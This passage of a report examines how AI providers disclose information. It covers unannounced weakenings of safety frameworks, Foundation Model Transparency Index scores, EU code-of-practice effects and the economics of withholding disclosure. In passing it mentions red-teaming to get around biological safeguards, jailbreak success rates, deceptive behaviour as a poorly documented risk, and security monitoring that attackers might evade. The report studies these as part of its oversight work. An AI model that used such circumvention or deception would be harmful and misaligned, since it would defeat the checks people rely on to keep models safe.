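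- silent: the account does not identify the change at all. OpenAI replaced a commitment to enable external research and government access with a clause that left outside testing to its discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this.

If *M* is the number of material changes in a revision, *P* the number partially announced and *S* the number that are silent, the silent revision rate has two forms:

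strict rate = (*S* + *P*)/*M*

lenient rate = *S*/*M*

Suppose the phone company's provider makes ten material changes to its framework and clearly announces four. It also now tests half as often, has dropped one trigger for extra tests and lets managers postpone the remaining extra tests, but its changelog covers these three changes only with the line "updated our testing schedule". The last three changes, including the removal of a promise to work with outside testers, are not in the changelog. The strict rate counts the three vaguely described changes as well as the three missing ones, so it is (3 + 3)/10, or 60%. The lenient rate counts only the missing ones, so it is 3/10, or 30%.

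The result depends partly on how finely a researcher divides the text. If the promise to outside testers counted as three commitments (to give them access, pay them and let them publish), there would be twelve material changes, five of them silent. The strict rate would rise to 67% and the lenient rate to 42%.

The companies published some account of the revision for eight of the twelve real pairs. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which the companies announced 140, partially announced 134 and did not announce 118. The strict rate was 64% (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%) and the lenient rate was 30% (26% to 35%). The other four pairs belong to xAI, which published no account of any revision, so Zhu could not calculate a rate for them. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as unannounced would raise the overall strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

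Anthropic's account of its February 2026 rewrite ran to more than 14,000 words, but 58 of the 86 material changes were still silent by the strict standard. Across the eight pairs, the share of silent changes by this standard was lower where companies had listed more separate items, and was only weakly related to the number of words. The share was 61% for itemised changelogs and 70% for narrative accounts, but with so few pairs this difference could easily be due to chance.

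### Which changes companies leave out

Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 75% of them, the company weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. Excluding moved commitments hardly affects this figure, and excluding changes that strengthened a commitment in one respect but weakened it in another lowers it only to 70%.

Some commitments were checkable before providers weakened them. Until June 2026, xAI's framework required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The limit was generous, but anyone with the test could have checked whether a model met it. The "systemic risk acceptance criteria" that replaced it contain no such number. Google DeepMind had used the figure "2x" to illustrate one of its thresholds, a substantial acceleration of AI progress. It removed the figure and said it had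 "sharpened" its definitions.

The 75% leaves out 173 new commitments, so it does not mean that frameworks became weaker overall. New and strengthened commitments together slightly outnumber those that companies weakened, removed or moved. But counting commitments can't show whether frameworks became weaker or stronger, because a new promise that a company "may" do something does not make up for an old promise that it "will" stop training.

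By the strict standard, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. Weakenings were silent more often in seven of the eight pairs, though some pairs had only two or four strengthenings. By the lenient standard, the rates were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Companies were therefore about as likely to omit a weakening altogether as a strengthening, but with weakenings they more often mentioned the subject without making the change clear. Zhu infers no intent from this, and notes that the people who write changelogs may be keener to describe the new measures they worked on.

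The study's only author, Zhu, designed the rules, held the hypothesis and settled the disputed cases. A Claude model did the first round of coding under Zhu's direction, and Claude models did all the independent checks, so no second person coded the changes. Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, makes Claude. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments. They mostly agreed with Zhu on which changes were material, but agreement on whether companies had announced them fell below the usual threshold for drawing even tentative conclusions.

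This uncertainty makes the lenient rate much less reliable than the strict rate. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined disputed cases, mostly because Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partially announced. The strict rate, which counts both classes as silent, fell only from 67% to 64%. On the fifty-commitment sample, the other models produced strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% from Zhu's coding. When Zhu grouped all the changes within a section of a framework into one unit, the strict rate was 49%. Companies therefore seem to fail to clearly identify between half and two-thirds of their material changes.

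### What a redline adds

A redline is a copy of a document with every insertion and deletion marked. Of the seven companies with more than one version, only Anthropic publishes redlines, and it has done so for five of its eight revisions. Zhu assumed the redlines were complete and gave these five revisions a silent revision rate of zero by definition. Zhu then tested the assumption on the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026.

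Anthropic described that revision as two minor clarifications and some smaller edits for style and clarity. Zhu found five material changes among 61 commitments. Four weakened a commitment and one added a new one. The redline marked all five, but someone who read only Anthropic's version history and changelog would have missed one change completely and learned only the general subject of another. The missed change affected which internal models a Risk Report must cover. Zhu's definition of "material" is broad enough that Anthropic may reasonably have thought these changes minor, but readers could use the redline to judge for themselves.

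A redline doesn't show which edits matter. This one had 15 marked passages, six of them editorial. Five of the changes were material, and for two of those Anthropic published nothing showing whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. Redlines are least useful for the largest revisions. In a complete rewrite, nearly every line would be marked, and a list of the old commitments and what became of each would be easier to use. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, and Anthropic published no redline for it.

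To check a record of changes, readers also need to be able to find the old text. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework with a different file that had the same version number. The old file covered models that matched or exceeded the most capable ones, while the new file covered only those that exceeded them. The changelog of Anthropic's separate compliance document describes four versions, but the company had withdrawn the first three when Zhu looked for them. A provider should therefore give every altered file a new version number and date, and keep the old files online.

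Anthropic does this better for its own safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* page keeps the original wording of goals that it has completed or substantially changed. One goal from February 2026 was to build an internal method of finding ways around its biological safeguards. The method had to work at least as well as the combined efforts of the people Anthropic pays to find such weaknesses through its bug bounty. The page gives a target date of January 2027 and a completion date of 6 October 2026. Anthropic graded its own work, but readers can compare the result with the original goal.

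### Should providers have to list every change?

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, so that readers can check the list against the text. Current rules in California and the EU require a justification or a more general account of the changes. Such an account can reveal little, as Microsoft's line about its "update cadence" shows.

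Providers have good reasons to revise their frameworks. When it released version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had learned a lot about the policy's benefits and shortcomings from more than two years of experience. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which it calls a "living document", adds that nobody can yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model is dangerous or which safeguards will be enough. A company that fixed those details too early might have to keep running a test that no longer measured anything useful.

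Anthropic also says it dropped its earlier commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors do because, if one developer stopped while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues instead that when one company weakens its standards, competition gives the others a market incentive to follow. It adds that these companies define safety, judge whether they have met their own definition and revise their commitments unilaterally.

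These arguments are about whether a company should be free to change its commitments, and Zhu's proposal would leave it free to do so. A company that changes a commitment because it has learned something can list the change and explain what it learned. Flexibility makes a complete list more important, because the more often a policy changes, the less a reader can rely on an earlier reading of it.

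Describing every material change takes time, and Meta's 2026 revision contained 81 of them. Companies and regulators would disagree about what is material, and a company could hide one serious weakening among dozens of trivial entries. These problems seem manageable, particularly because the staff who rewrite a commitment already know what they changed. A short summary at the top could list the most important weakenings.

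The list of edits should also show whether any current or forthcoming model would have faced stricter treatment under the old wording. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model had come close to a critical threshold for cybersecurity. A company may learn most about a threshold as a model approaches it, but that is also when the company has the most to gain from moving the threshold. Readers couldn't tell from the list whether a company made a change because of what it had learned or what it stood to gain, but they would know which model benefited.

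A more serious problem is that a duty to record every change could encourage providers to write vague frameworks, since a company with few precise commitments would have few changes to list. This is especially likely where breaking a precise promise can lead to a fine. Regulators could counter this by requiring a minimum level of detail. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California faces in putting its law into practice.

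## How much do providers disclose now?

Providers publish a good deal about what their models can do and how customers may use them, but much less about training data, computing power and what happens after release. The evidence comes mostly from researchers who list what a provider could disclose and count how many of those items it does disclose. The longest-running count is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the scorecard that supplied the indicators for Bommasani and colleagues' report template. The third and latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), came out in December 2025, and no 2026 edition had appeared a year later. A journal published the same paper in 2026, so figures cited with that date are not new results.

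The scores are for each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 4. The companies have since released newer models, and the law has changed.

### How the Index scores a company

The 2025 edition has 100 indicators: 34 on what went into a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use afterwards. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and a sample answer, and a company earns one point or none for each. For example, one indicator covers the five largest sources of licensed training data, and another covers how often the company enforces its acceptable use rules.

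Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to write reports covering all 100 indicators, and seven agreed. The researchers wrote reports for six more from public documents, with help from an AI agent. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on 8. It also returned irrelevant material, so the researchers reviewed everything it found. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that declined to take part, and they have no score.

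Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 89% of them. They then sent each company its provisional scores, and the companies' replies raised the average score by almost ten points. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while the other six averaged 25. Part of the gap is because only the company can supply some answers, such as an organisation chart of the staff who build its model. But the companies that wrote reports may also be more open in general. On six indicators that anyone can check from public material, such as whether people can download the model, they averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5.

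### The 2025 scores

The thirteen companies averaged 40.7 out of 100.

| Company | Model | Score | Change since 2024 | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | Down by less than 10 | Company |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | −6 | Company |
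| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | New | Index team |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | New | Index team |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 | −37 | Index team |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | New | Index team |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | New | Index team |

IBM's score is the highest in any edition and includes six points that no other company earned. The top three companies all sell their models mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, and so has more reason than an ordinary consumer to ask how the provider made the model. That can't be the whole explanation, because Amazon, which they put in the same group, scored 39.

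Companies that let people download their models don't always disclose much about how they made them. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released their models' weights but scored below average for transparency, while Writer kept its weights private and came second.

### What companies leave out

Companies disclosed the least about the properties of their training data, such as its size, languages and subject matter. They earned 15% of the available points on this topic, and eight of the thirteen earned none. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, even though journalists had widely reported on such deals. Companies also scored low on usage data (25%), computing power (26%) and the model's impact, meaning who uses it and for what (29%). Only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost to build, about $10 million for IBM's and $7 million to $8 million for Writer's.

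The thirteen providers scored highest on protections for developers who build on the model (75%), acceptable use policies (69%) and information about the release (69%). All of them published terms of use and a log of changes to the model. Providers have their own reasons to publish both, since terms of use protect them in court and a change log helps customers keep up with new versions.

Twelve of the thirteen companies published test results on their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM also published the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't rule out that the models had trained on some of those questions.

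Companies disclosed less about safety. Four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their models for risks before release and published the results alongside the models. Eight described the safeguards they had trained into the model, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well the safeguards worked.

Later reviews suggest that some of these gaps have narrowed. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* covers 13 organisations and draws on more than 150 documents. It concludes that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs. But nobody outside the companies knows how often harms and serious incidents occur. Providers publish figures on child sexual abuse material, for example, but not on how often people misuse their models in other ways.

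Disclosure of training data remains weak even among providers that give their models away. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires.

Environmental disclosure is patchy. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) notes that Google publishes the energy and emissions of an average prompt to its Gemini apps but leaves out training. Meta does the reverse, publishing training emissions for each Llama model. For Llama 3.3 it gave two figures: 11,390 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, based on the electricity grids where the training took place, and effectively zero, based on the renewable electricity Meta bought. Meta could have disclosed only the second figure, which would have given readers a very different impression.

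### How much of the fall is real?

The average score was 37 in 2023, when the Index covered ten developers. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* applied the same 100 indicators to 14 developers, and the average rose to 58. Much of that rise came from a change of method. The team asked companies to write reports for the first time, and the companies released new information on an average of about 17 indicators each.

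The average then fell by 17 points in 2025, but the team had changed which companies it scored and which indicators it used. Companies also cooperated less. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report dropped from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

By a rough estimate from the published scores, about half of the 17-point fall in the average from 2024 to 2025 came from adding four low-scoring companies, and only 5 or 6 points came from companies whose own scores fell. The nine companies scored in both years averaged about 55 in 2024, 3 points below the average for all 14 developers, and 49 in 2025. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, which pulled the overall 2025 average down to 41.

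Even that smaller fall is uncertain because the indicators changed. Of the 100 indicators, only nine stayed the same, 36 were revised and 55 were new. Some were deliberately made stricter. A company could once earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even one as broad as "text generation", but now it must list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore lose points, so Amazon's drop of 2 points or Anthropic's of 5 is little evidence that either company disclosed less.

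Mistral's drop of 37 is too large to dismiss in this way, but it also has several causes. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its flagship changed from a downloadable model to a closed one.

The best evidence of a real decline is that companies stopped publishing information they had published before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs had disclosed the size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes) and the energy it used for training, but disclosed neither for its newer model. Meta had disclosed how many chips it used for an earlier model, but for Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use, not the number of chips. These cases don't depend on how anyone scored them, but they are selected examples and can't show how common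 such withdrawals were.

The six companies that appear in all three editions averaged 36 points in 2023 and 43 in 2025, but their ranking almost reversed. Among the six, Meta fell from first to last and OpenAI from second to second-to-last, while AI21 Labs rose from 25 points to 66. Established companies probably disclosed slightly less in 2025 than in 2024, and the differences between them probably grew much larger.

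### A count that favours safety

Even published information can be hard to find because section names vary so much. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined documents for five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52 and training under 38. A reader who searched several cards for the heading "Intended use" could wrongly conclude that most providers had left that information out.

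Mamirov and colleagues then built software to score documents in a common format. For each item on their list, the software searches the web for information, and three language models vote on whether the item is described in detail, only mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human scorers, so it is hard to know how far to trust the votes.

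The scoring list gives 25% of the marks to safety evaluation and 20% to critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. Deceptive behaviour, worth 4 points per model, was the most poorly documented item. The 50 models together lost 148 of the 200 available points for it, compared with 124 of 200 for hallucinations and 116 of 200 for child safety.

xAI scored about 80% on this scale, among the best results, although it tied for last place in the Index. The weights explain much of the difference. xAI earned no more than 3 of the Index's 34 points for what went into a model. The Atlas gives data, hardware, software and energy only 20% of the marks, so a provider could disclose nothing about any of them and still score 80%. The two teams also looked at different documents. The Index covers Grok 3, whereas Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the card for the later Grok 4.1, which deals mainly with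 refusals, resistance to attacks and dangerous uses. xAI may have become more open about safety in the meantime, but the two scores can't show whether it did.

### Social impacts

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares the detail in 186 reports that developers released alongside their models with that in 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. It scores each source from 0 to 3 on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of data labellers and content moderators. A vague remark such as "we check for bias" earns 1, a result with little explanation of the method earns 2, and a result that readers could properly understand earns 3.

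Developers' own reports scored 0.77 on average, and outsiders' reports scored 2.64. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the developers because the researchers found outside papers by searching for each subject. A paper about bias is bound to contain some detail on bias, whereas a developer's report scored zero on any subject it left out.

Outsiders can't make up for every omission. They can test a model for stereotypes by prompting it, but they can't measure what the developer paid its data workers. Only 8% of the developers' reports contained anything on data workers' labour, and outsiders had published almost nothing about it.

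The average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. Developers used to publish this information, so a lack of methods can't explain the decline. The trend for bias is less steady. Meta gave detailed results for its early models and only vague remarks for its most recent one, but the average across all developers recovered from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third.

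This study ranks companies very differently from the Index:

| Company | Index score, 2025 (0–100) | Average detail on social impacts (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 0.29 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 0.51 |
| Google | 41 | 1.30 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0.77 |
| Meta | 31 | 1.18 |
| Mistral | 18 | 0.32 |

AI21 Labs has the highest Index score of the seven and the lowest score for social impacts. The second column averages several models from each company, including old ones, so Meta benefits from reports it wrote years ago. A company can also earn Index points on many subjects, such as usage policies and ways to report security flaws, without testing its model for bias.

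### The millions of other models

The companies in these studies make only a small fraction of all models. Hugging Face hosts more than three million, many adapted from someone else's model. In 2024, Liang and colleagues published a census of 32,111 model cards from the site. According to the summary of their work in *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026), fewer than half of the models had a card, and the cards rarely included anything about limitations or environmental impact.

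By September 2026, 66% of the models Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found on the site had a card. They counted any card file, even one without meaningful content, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Chae and colleagues found that nearly all of the most popular models have a card.

More than 90% of Mamirov and colleagues' 100 cards had something on the model's architecture, its test results and the computing power it requires. About 65% had something on safety evaluation and 60% on bias, though often without much detail.

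### Is regulation having an effect?

The EU's obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. If the code has made providers more open, those that signed it should have better documentation than those that didn't.

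*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for German public bodies, scored the public documentation of 39 models from 13 providers. Nearly all of its 21 questions are based on the code. The average score was 26.9 out of 42. Models from providers that had signed the code averaged 27.6, and the rest averaged 26.3.

Signatories have this small lead only because one of the 21 questions is whether the provider signed the code, and signing earns two points. Without that question, signatories would average 25.6, slightly less than the other providers. They scored higher on intended uses and usage policies but lower on training data, computing power and energy.

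The result still doesn't show that the code has failed. Many of the models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, came out before the code existed. The group that didn't sign also had more open-weight models, whose providers can hardly avoid revealing the architecture. The code mainly requires signatories to keep documentation ready for regulators and the companies that build on their models. It only encourages them to publish that documentation, so a signatory could have greatly improved its records without raising its score.

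One provider, the Swiss AI initiative, does seem to have written its documentation with the law in mind. It designed its model, Apertus 70B, to comply with the AI Act, and the model received the highest score, 38.

In the Index, companies that had signed at least part of the code led the rest by 11 points. Without IBM, the lead would be 4 points. Wan and colleagues don't attribute the lead to the code, because it came out when their work was half done. They expect later scores to rise because the Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training data.

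Mojica-Hanke and colleagues looked for a more direct sign of the AI Act's influence by searching more than 4.2 million model, dataset and application cards on Hugging Face for mentions of the law. After removing false matches, they had 1,394 cards, or 0.033% of the total. Of the 1,012 model cards among them, 94% stated that the model complied or that somebody was responsible for compliance. These statements were usually a sentence or a short paragraph and seldom explained how the owner had complied.

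A few owners argued that the Act didn't apply to them. One said that training the model had taken too little computing power for the Act to apply. The owner attributed this threshold to the Act, but it comes from guidelines that aren't legally binding.

The low total is weak evidence that providers are ignoring the law. Its documentation duties apply to providers of general-purpose models and are lighter for many open-source ones, and a provider can meet them without naming the Act on a model card. The researchers also searched only about a month after fines became possible. In one case they found, the owner of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 retired both rather than document them better, partly to get ahead of the Act's requirements.

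### Why a high count doesn't make a model trustworthy

The studies agree most closely on which subjects providers disclose least. Dalerci and colleagues found that providers earned 97% of the available points for describing a model's architecture and design, 48% for training and data, and 11.5% for computing power and energy. Data and computing power are also among the lowest-scoring subjects in the Index. These findings are fairly solid because the researchers asked different questions about mostly different models.

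Company rankings are much less reliable because they depend on which subjects a researcher includes, how much weight each one gets, and whether companies could supply answers privately. For example, OpenAI came second of twelve in Stelling and colleagues' study of safety frameworks, but seventh of thirteen in the Index.

Even a perfect ranking would measure only how much companies disclose. IBM earned a point for publishing its risk evaluation results, including a score of 0.81 for avoiding leaks of personal information (higher is better), and would have earned the same point with a score of 0.30. A company can also earn some points by stating that it doesn't have the information and naming the supplier that does. This sensibly rewards candour, but the reader still doesn't get the information.

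The MÖVE benchmark covers both documentation and performance. Google's Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B each scored 31 out of 42 for documentation, but the larger model did better at summarising documents, answering questions and identifying topics, with an average of 0.696 against 0.625. Their documentation scores therefore give no reason to choose the better-performing model.

*Silent Updates* (2026), which also scores providers' disclosures, cautions that a low score reflects a lack of public information and is not evidence of misconduct.

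Providers can also tailor their disclosures to raise their scores. Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that a company might concentrate on the sections worth the most marks and neglect the rest, but they hope that requiring detail will make this harder. However, scorers judge only whether an answer is specific enough, so a false answer can still earn marks.

For a customer, a provider's individual answers are more useful than its total score. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects the reports behind the scores. Suppose the phone company wants to know what happens if one of its customers asks a provider to delete a conversation. Wan and colleagues found that the privacy policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI, among others, did not explain whether or how the company would also remove that person's data from its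 training data. The phone company could ask about this before signing a contract, whatever the provider's overall score.

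## Why do providers withhold information?

According to a well-known argument in economics, providers shouldn't be able to withhold much. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) summarises this "unravelling" argument, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. The company with the best news discloses it to stand out. Buyers then conclude that the silent companies have something worse to report. This gives the company with the second-best news a reason to disclose, and so on until every company has disclosed.

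### The argument in numbers

Suppose providers' quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100, each provider knows its own quality and can prove it, and buyers pay what they expect a model's quality to be. If nobody discloses, buyers value every model at the average, 50. Providers above 50 gain by proving their quality, so they disclose. The silent providers now range from 0 to 50, and buyers value them at 25. Providers between 25 and 50 then disclose too, buyers value the remaining silent providers at 12.5, and the process continues until every provider except the worst has disclosed.

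Now suppose that disclosing costs a provider 10. At first only providers above 60 disclose, because the others would end up with less than 50. The value of silence falls to 30, so providers above 40 disclose, and it falls again to 20. The process stops at a quality *t* where a provider does equally well either way. Buyers value the silent providers, who range from 0 to *t*, at *t*/2, so

*t* − 10 = *t*/2

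and *t* is 20. Providers below 20 stay silent. The cut-off is always twice the cost, up to a cost of 50, so a cost of 30 would keep 60% of providers silent.

Providers don't necessarily disclose more when the market becomes more valuable. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves that if the value at stake and the cost of disclosing grow in the same proportion, the probability of disclosure stays the same. If quality ranged from 0 to 1,000 and disclosure cost 100, the one in five providers below 200 would still stay silent. This may matter for AI because a provider's secrets become more valuable as its models do.

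### Why it doesn't work for AI

The argument depends on buyers noticing silence. Suppose half of them don't, and still value a silent provider's model at 50. If a silent provider earns the average of what the two groups would pay, it earns (50 + *t*/2)/2. Providers below about 33 then stay silent even if disclosure is free. If disclosure costs 10, the cut-off is nearly 47, compared with 20 when all buyers notice silence.

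Missing information is easy to overlook in long documents. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards gathered in September 2026. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or roughly two hours' reading each. The paper describes Grok 4.6 as the first Grok model with any extensive card, but xAI (now doing business as SpaceXAI) had published a 22-page card for Grok 4.5 in July. People who collect these documents can miss one, so an ordinary customer is unlikely to notice a missing paragraph.

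In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, OpenAI committed to assigning each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused the company of breaking the law by leaving them out. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and that a different policy, its Preparedness Framework, remained the foundation of its approach. All three models had system cards, so a customer who didn't know about the promised tiers would have had no reason to look for them.

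Customers also have little reason to single out one company for its silence when most of its competitors are silent too. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have run tests privately. Many of the 857 were probably minor versions, so the share may be higher for flagship models, but disclosure is still far from the nearly complete level we would expect if the unravelling argument held.

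Buyers must also be able to verify claims. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that unravelling fails when buyers don't know how much evidence a seller has and the seller can't prove that it has disclosed all of it. A hedge fund can hide its bad early years by pretending that it started trading later. Similarly, a provider can leave out a safety test if it dislikes the result, and readers can't tell that it ran the test.

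Even published results can be hard to interpret. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (July 2026) reports a score of 29% on SWE-Marathon, a test of very long programming tasks, and says the model beat all the other frontier models tested, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8 (26%) and Fable 5 (24%). A month later, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gave results for version 1.1 of the test. Grok 4.5 scored about the same as before, but Opus 4.8 scored 48.8% and Fable 5 scored 45%, which left Grok 4.5 last of eight models. SpaceXAI didn't hide the change, since it published both sets of results, but a customer who relied on the first card would have had a very different idea of how the models compared.

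Buyers in the numerical example all agree on what "better" means, but buyers of AI models often don't. *Silence is Safest* argues that a company may prefer to say nothing when it is unsure what its audience wants. For example, Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments. A vaccine laboratory might welcome a higher score, while a regulator might worry about it. Quality also has many dimensions, so a provider can publish its coding scores, leave out its safety results and still appear open.

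Finally, disclosure may cost a provider much more than the time it takes to write a card. Each of the six main reasons providers give for secrecy adds to this cost. Buyers who don't know how high the cost is can't tell whether a provider is silent because its model is poor or because disclosure would cost it a lot. Redaction, delay and confidential sharing with a regulator can lower the cost. If they reduced it from 10 to 2 in the example, only providers below 4 would stay silent.

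### Trade secrets

A training method can take years and large sums to develop, but a competitor may be able to copy it from a few pages. ARI suggests that secrecy matters most to start-ups whose only income comes from selling access to their models. It contrasts them with Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that selling access "isn't our business model". ARI compared only seven models from 2024, however. Meta's transparency score later fell below average, which suggests that its source of income wasn't enough to keep it open. ARI also points out that OpenAI released far more technical information about GPT-2, when the company operated as a research lab.

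*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* replies that companies lose little by publishing what their competitors already know, and that they can share more sensitive information with the government if the government keeps it secure. The report also argues that the industry's practices are still so immature that companies could disclose more without giving up much secrecy or security. This argument is plausible for facts such as the number of chips used in training, which Meta once published, but less so for a new training technique.

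Redaction should usually be enough to protect a provider's methods, because a provider can describe its data without revealing how it filtered or combined them. But redaction can hide too much. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) uses an EU form on which providers tick a box for the amount of text in their training data. One box covers 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold range. A much narrower range would still keep the methods secret. Delaying publication would also work for many technical details, since methods lose their commercial value as the field advances.

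### Helping rivals go faster

Providers also argue that disclosure could speed up AI development. If a company publishes a better way to automate AI research, competitors with weaker safeguards can use it too. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting parts of an assessment by METR in November 2026. The concern is legitimate, but withholding this information also serves the company's commercial interests, so an independent reviewer should judge whether each redaction is necessary.

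The case for secrecy is much stronger for methods than for results. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on how far AI is automating AI research. It reports that AI is taking over some parts of the process, but that humans remain involved and the company sees no significant acceleration overall. SpaceXAI's recent cards treat the ability to automate this research as a selling point, and publish scores on an internal test of tasks such as debugging the systems used for training. Rivals can learn from these scores roughly how capable the models are, but not how to build them.

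When providers withhold details to keep them from competitors, the best remedy is to share them confidentially with a regulator. Delaying publication also protects a company's lead, but it is risky for the public because, if AI research is accelerating, a report published six months late may describe a situation that no longer exists.

### Dangerous findings

A detailed account of how a model helped testers plan a biological attack could help somebody carry one out, and so could details of the prompts and tools that got the best performance from the model. This risk is the strongest reason for keeping some findings out of public documents permanently.

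But fear of misuse justifies withholding much less than companies sometimes do. According to the California report, general information about risks is safe to publish, especially when other models have already demonstrated those risks. The Grok 4.5 card gives scores for hazardous knowledge and reports that the model complied with 0.73% of the requests it should have refused when testers tried to get around its safeguards. It describes no dangerous experiment or successful attack. The same card calls the model's biological knowledge "sub-threshold", but its biology section doesn't state the threshold. Fear of misuse can't easily explain that omission, because stating the threshold would reveal only a number.

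Redaction works well for hazardous biological information, such as instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. Because this information stays dangerous over time, delaying its publication doesn't work. A government body with biosecurity expertise can still examine the unredacted evidence, and it is better placed than most readers to judge it.

### Security

A provider that describes exactly how its filters and monitoring work may show attackers how to avoid them. The California report accepts that companies should handle specific weaknesses carefully, but argues from experience in computer security that secrecy alone won't protect AI systems. It recommends telling the people who can fix a weakness before telling the public. Because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, several developers may need to be warned.

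Delaying disclosure of a flaw makes sense because the flaw becomes much less dangerous once companies have fixed it. But some flaws may have no known fix, and a company could use that to justify never disclosing them. In those cases, it could publish how often attacks succeed and keep the attack method confidential.

General descriptions of security carry less risk. The California report found it unclear whether leading developers used several recommended measures against model theft, including systems for detecting disloyal staff. A thief would gain very little from learning that a company has such a system, as long as the company doesn't explain how to evade it.

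### Lawsuits

Providers have good reason to worry that naming their data sources will lead to lawsuits. Courts may take years to settle whether a company can train a model on copyrighted work without permission. Until then, a company that believes it acted lawfully still takes on legal costs by publishing its sources, while a more secretive competitor avoids them.

But copyright owners want the list for this same reason. The California report adds that information about data sources can show whether training data contained images of child abuse, whether outsiders could have tampered with the data, and whether one developer has exclusive access to important material. The Grok 4.5 card describes most of the model's training data in one sentence, as publicly available data, data the company generated, and data it had secured the rights to. An author can't tell from this whether the company used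 their books.

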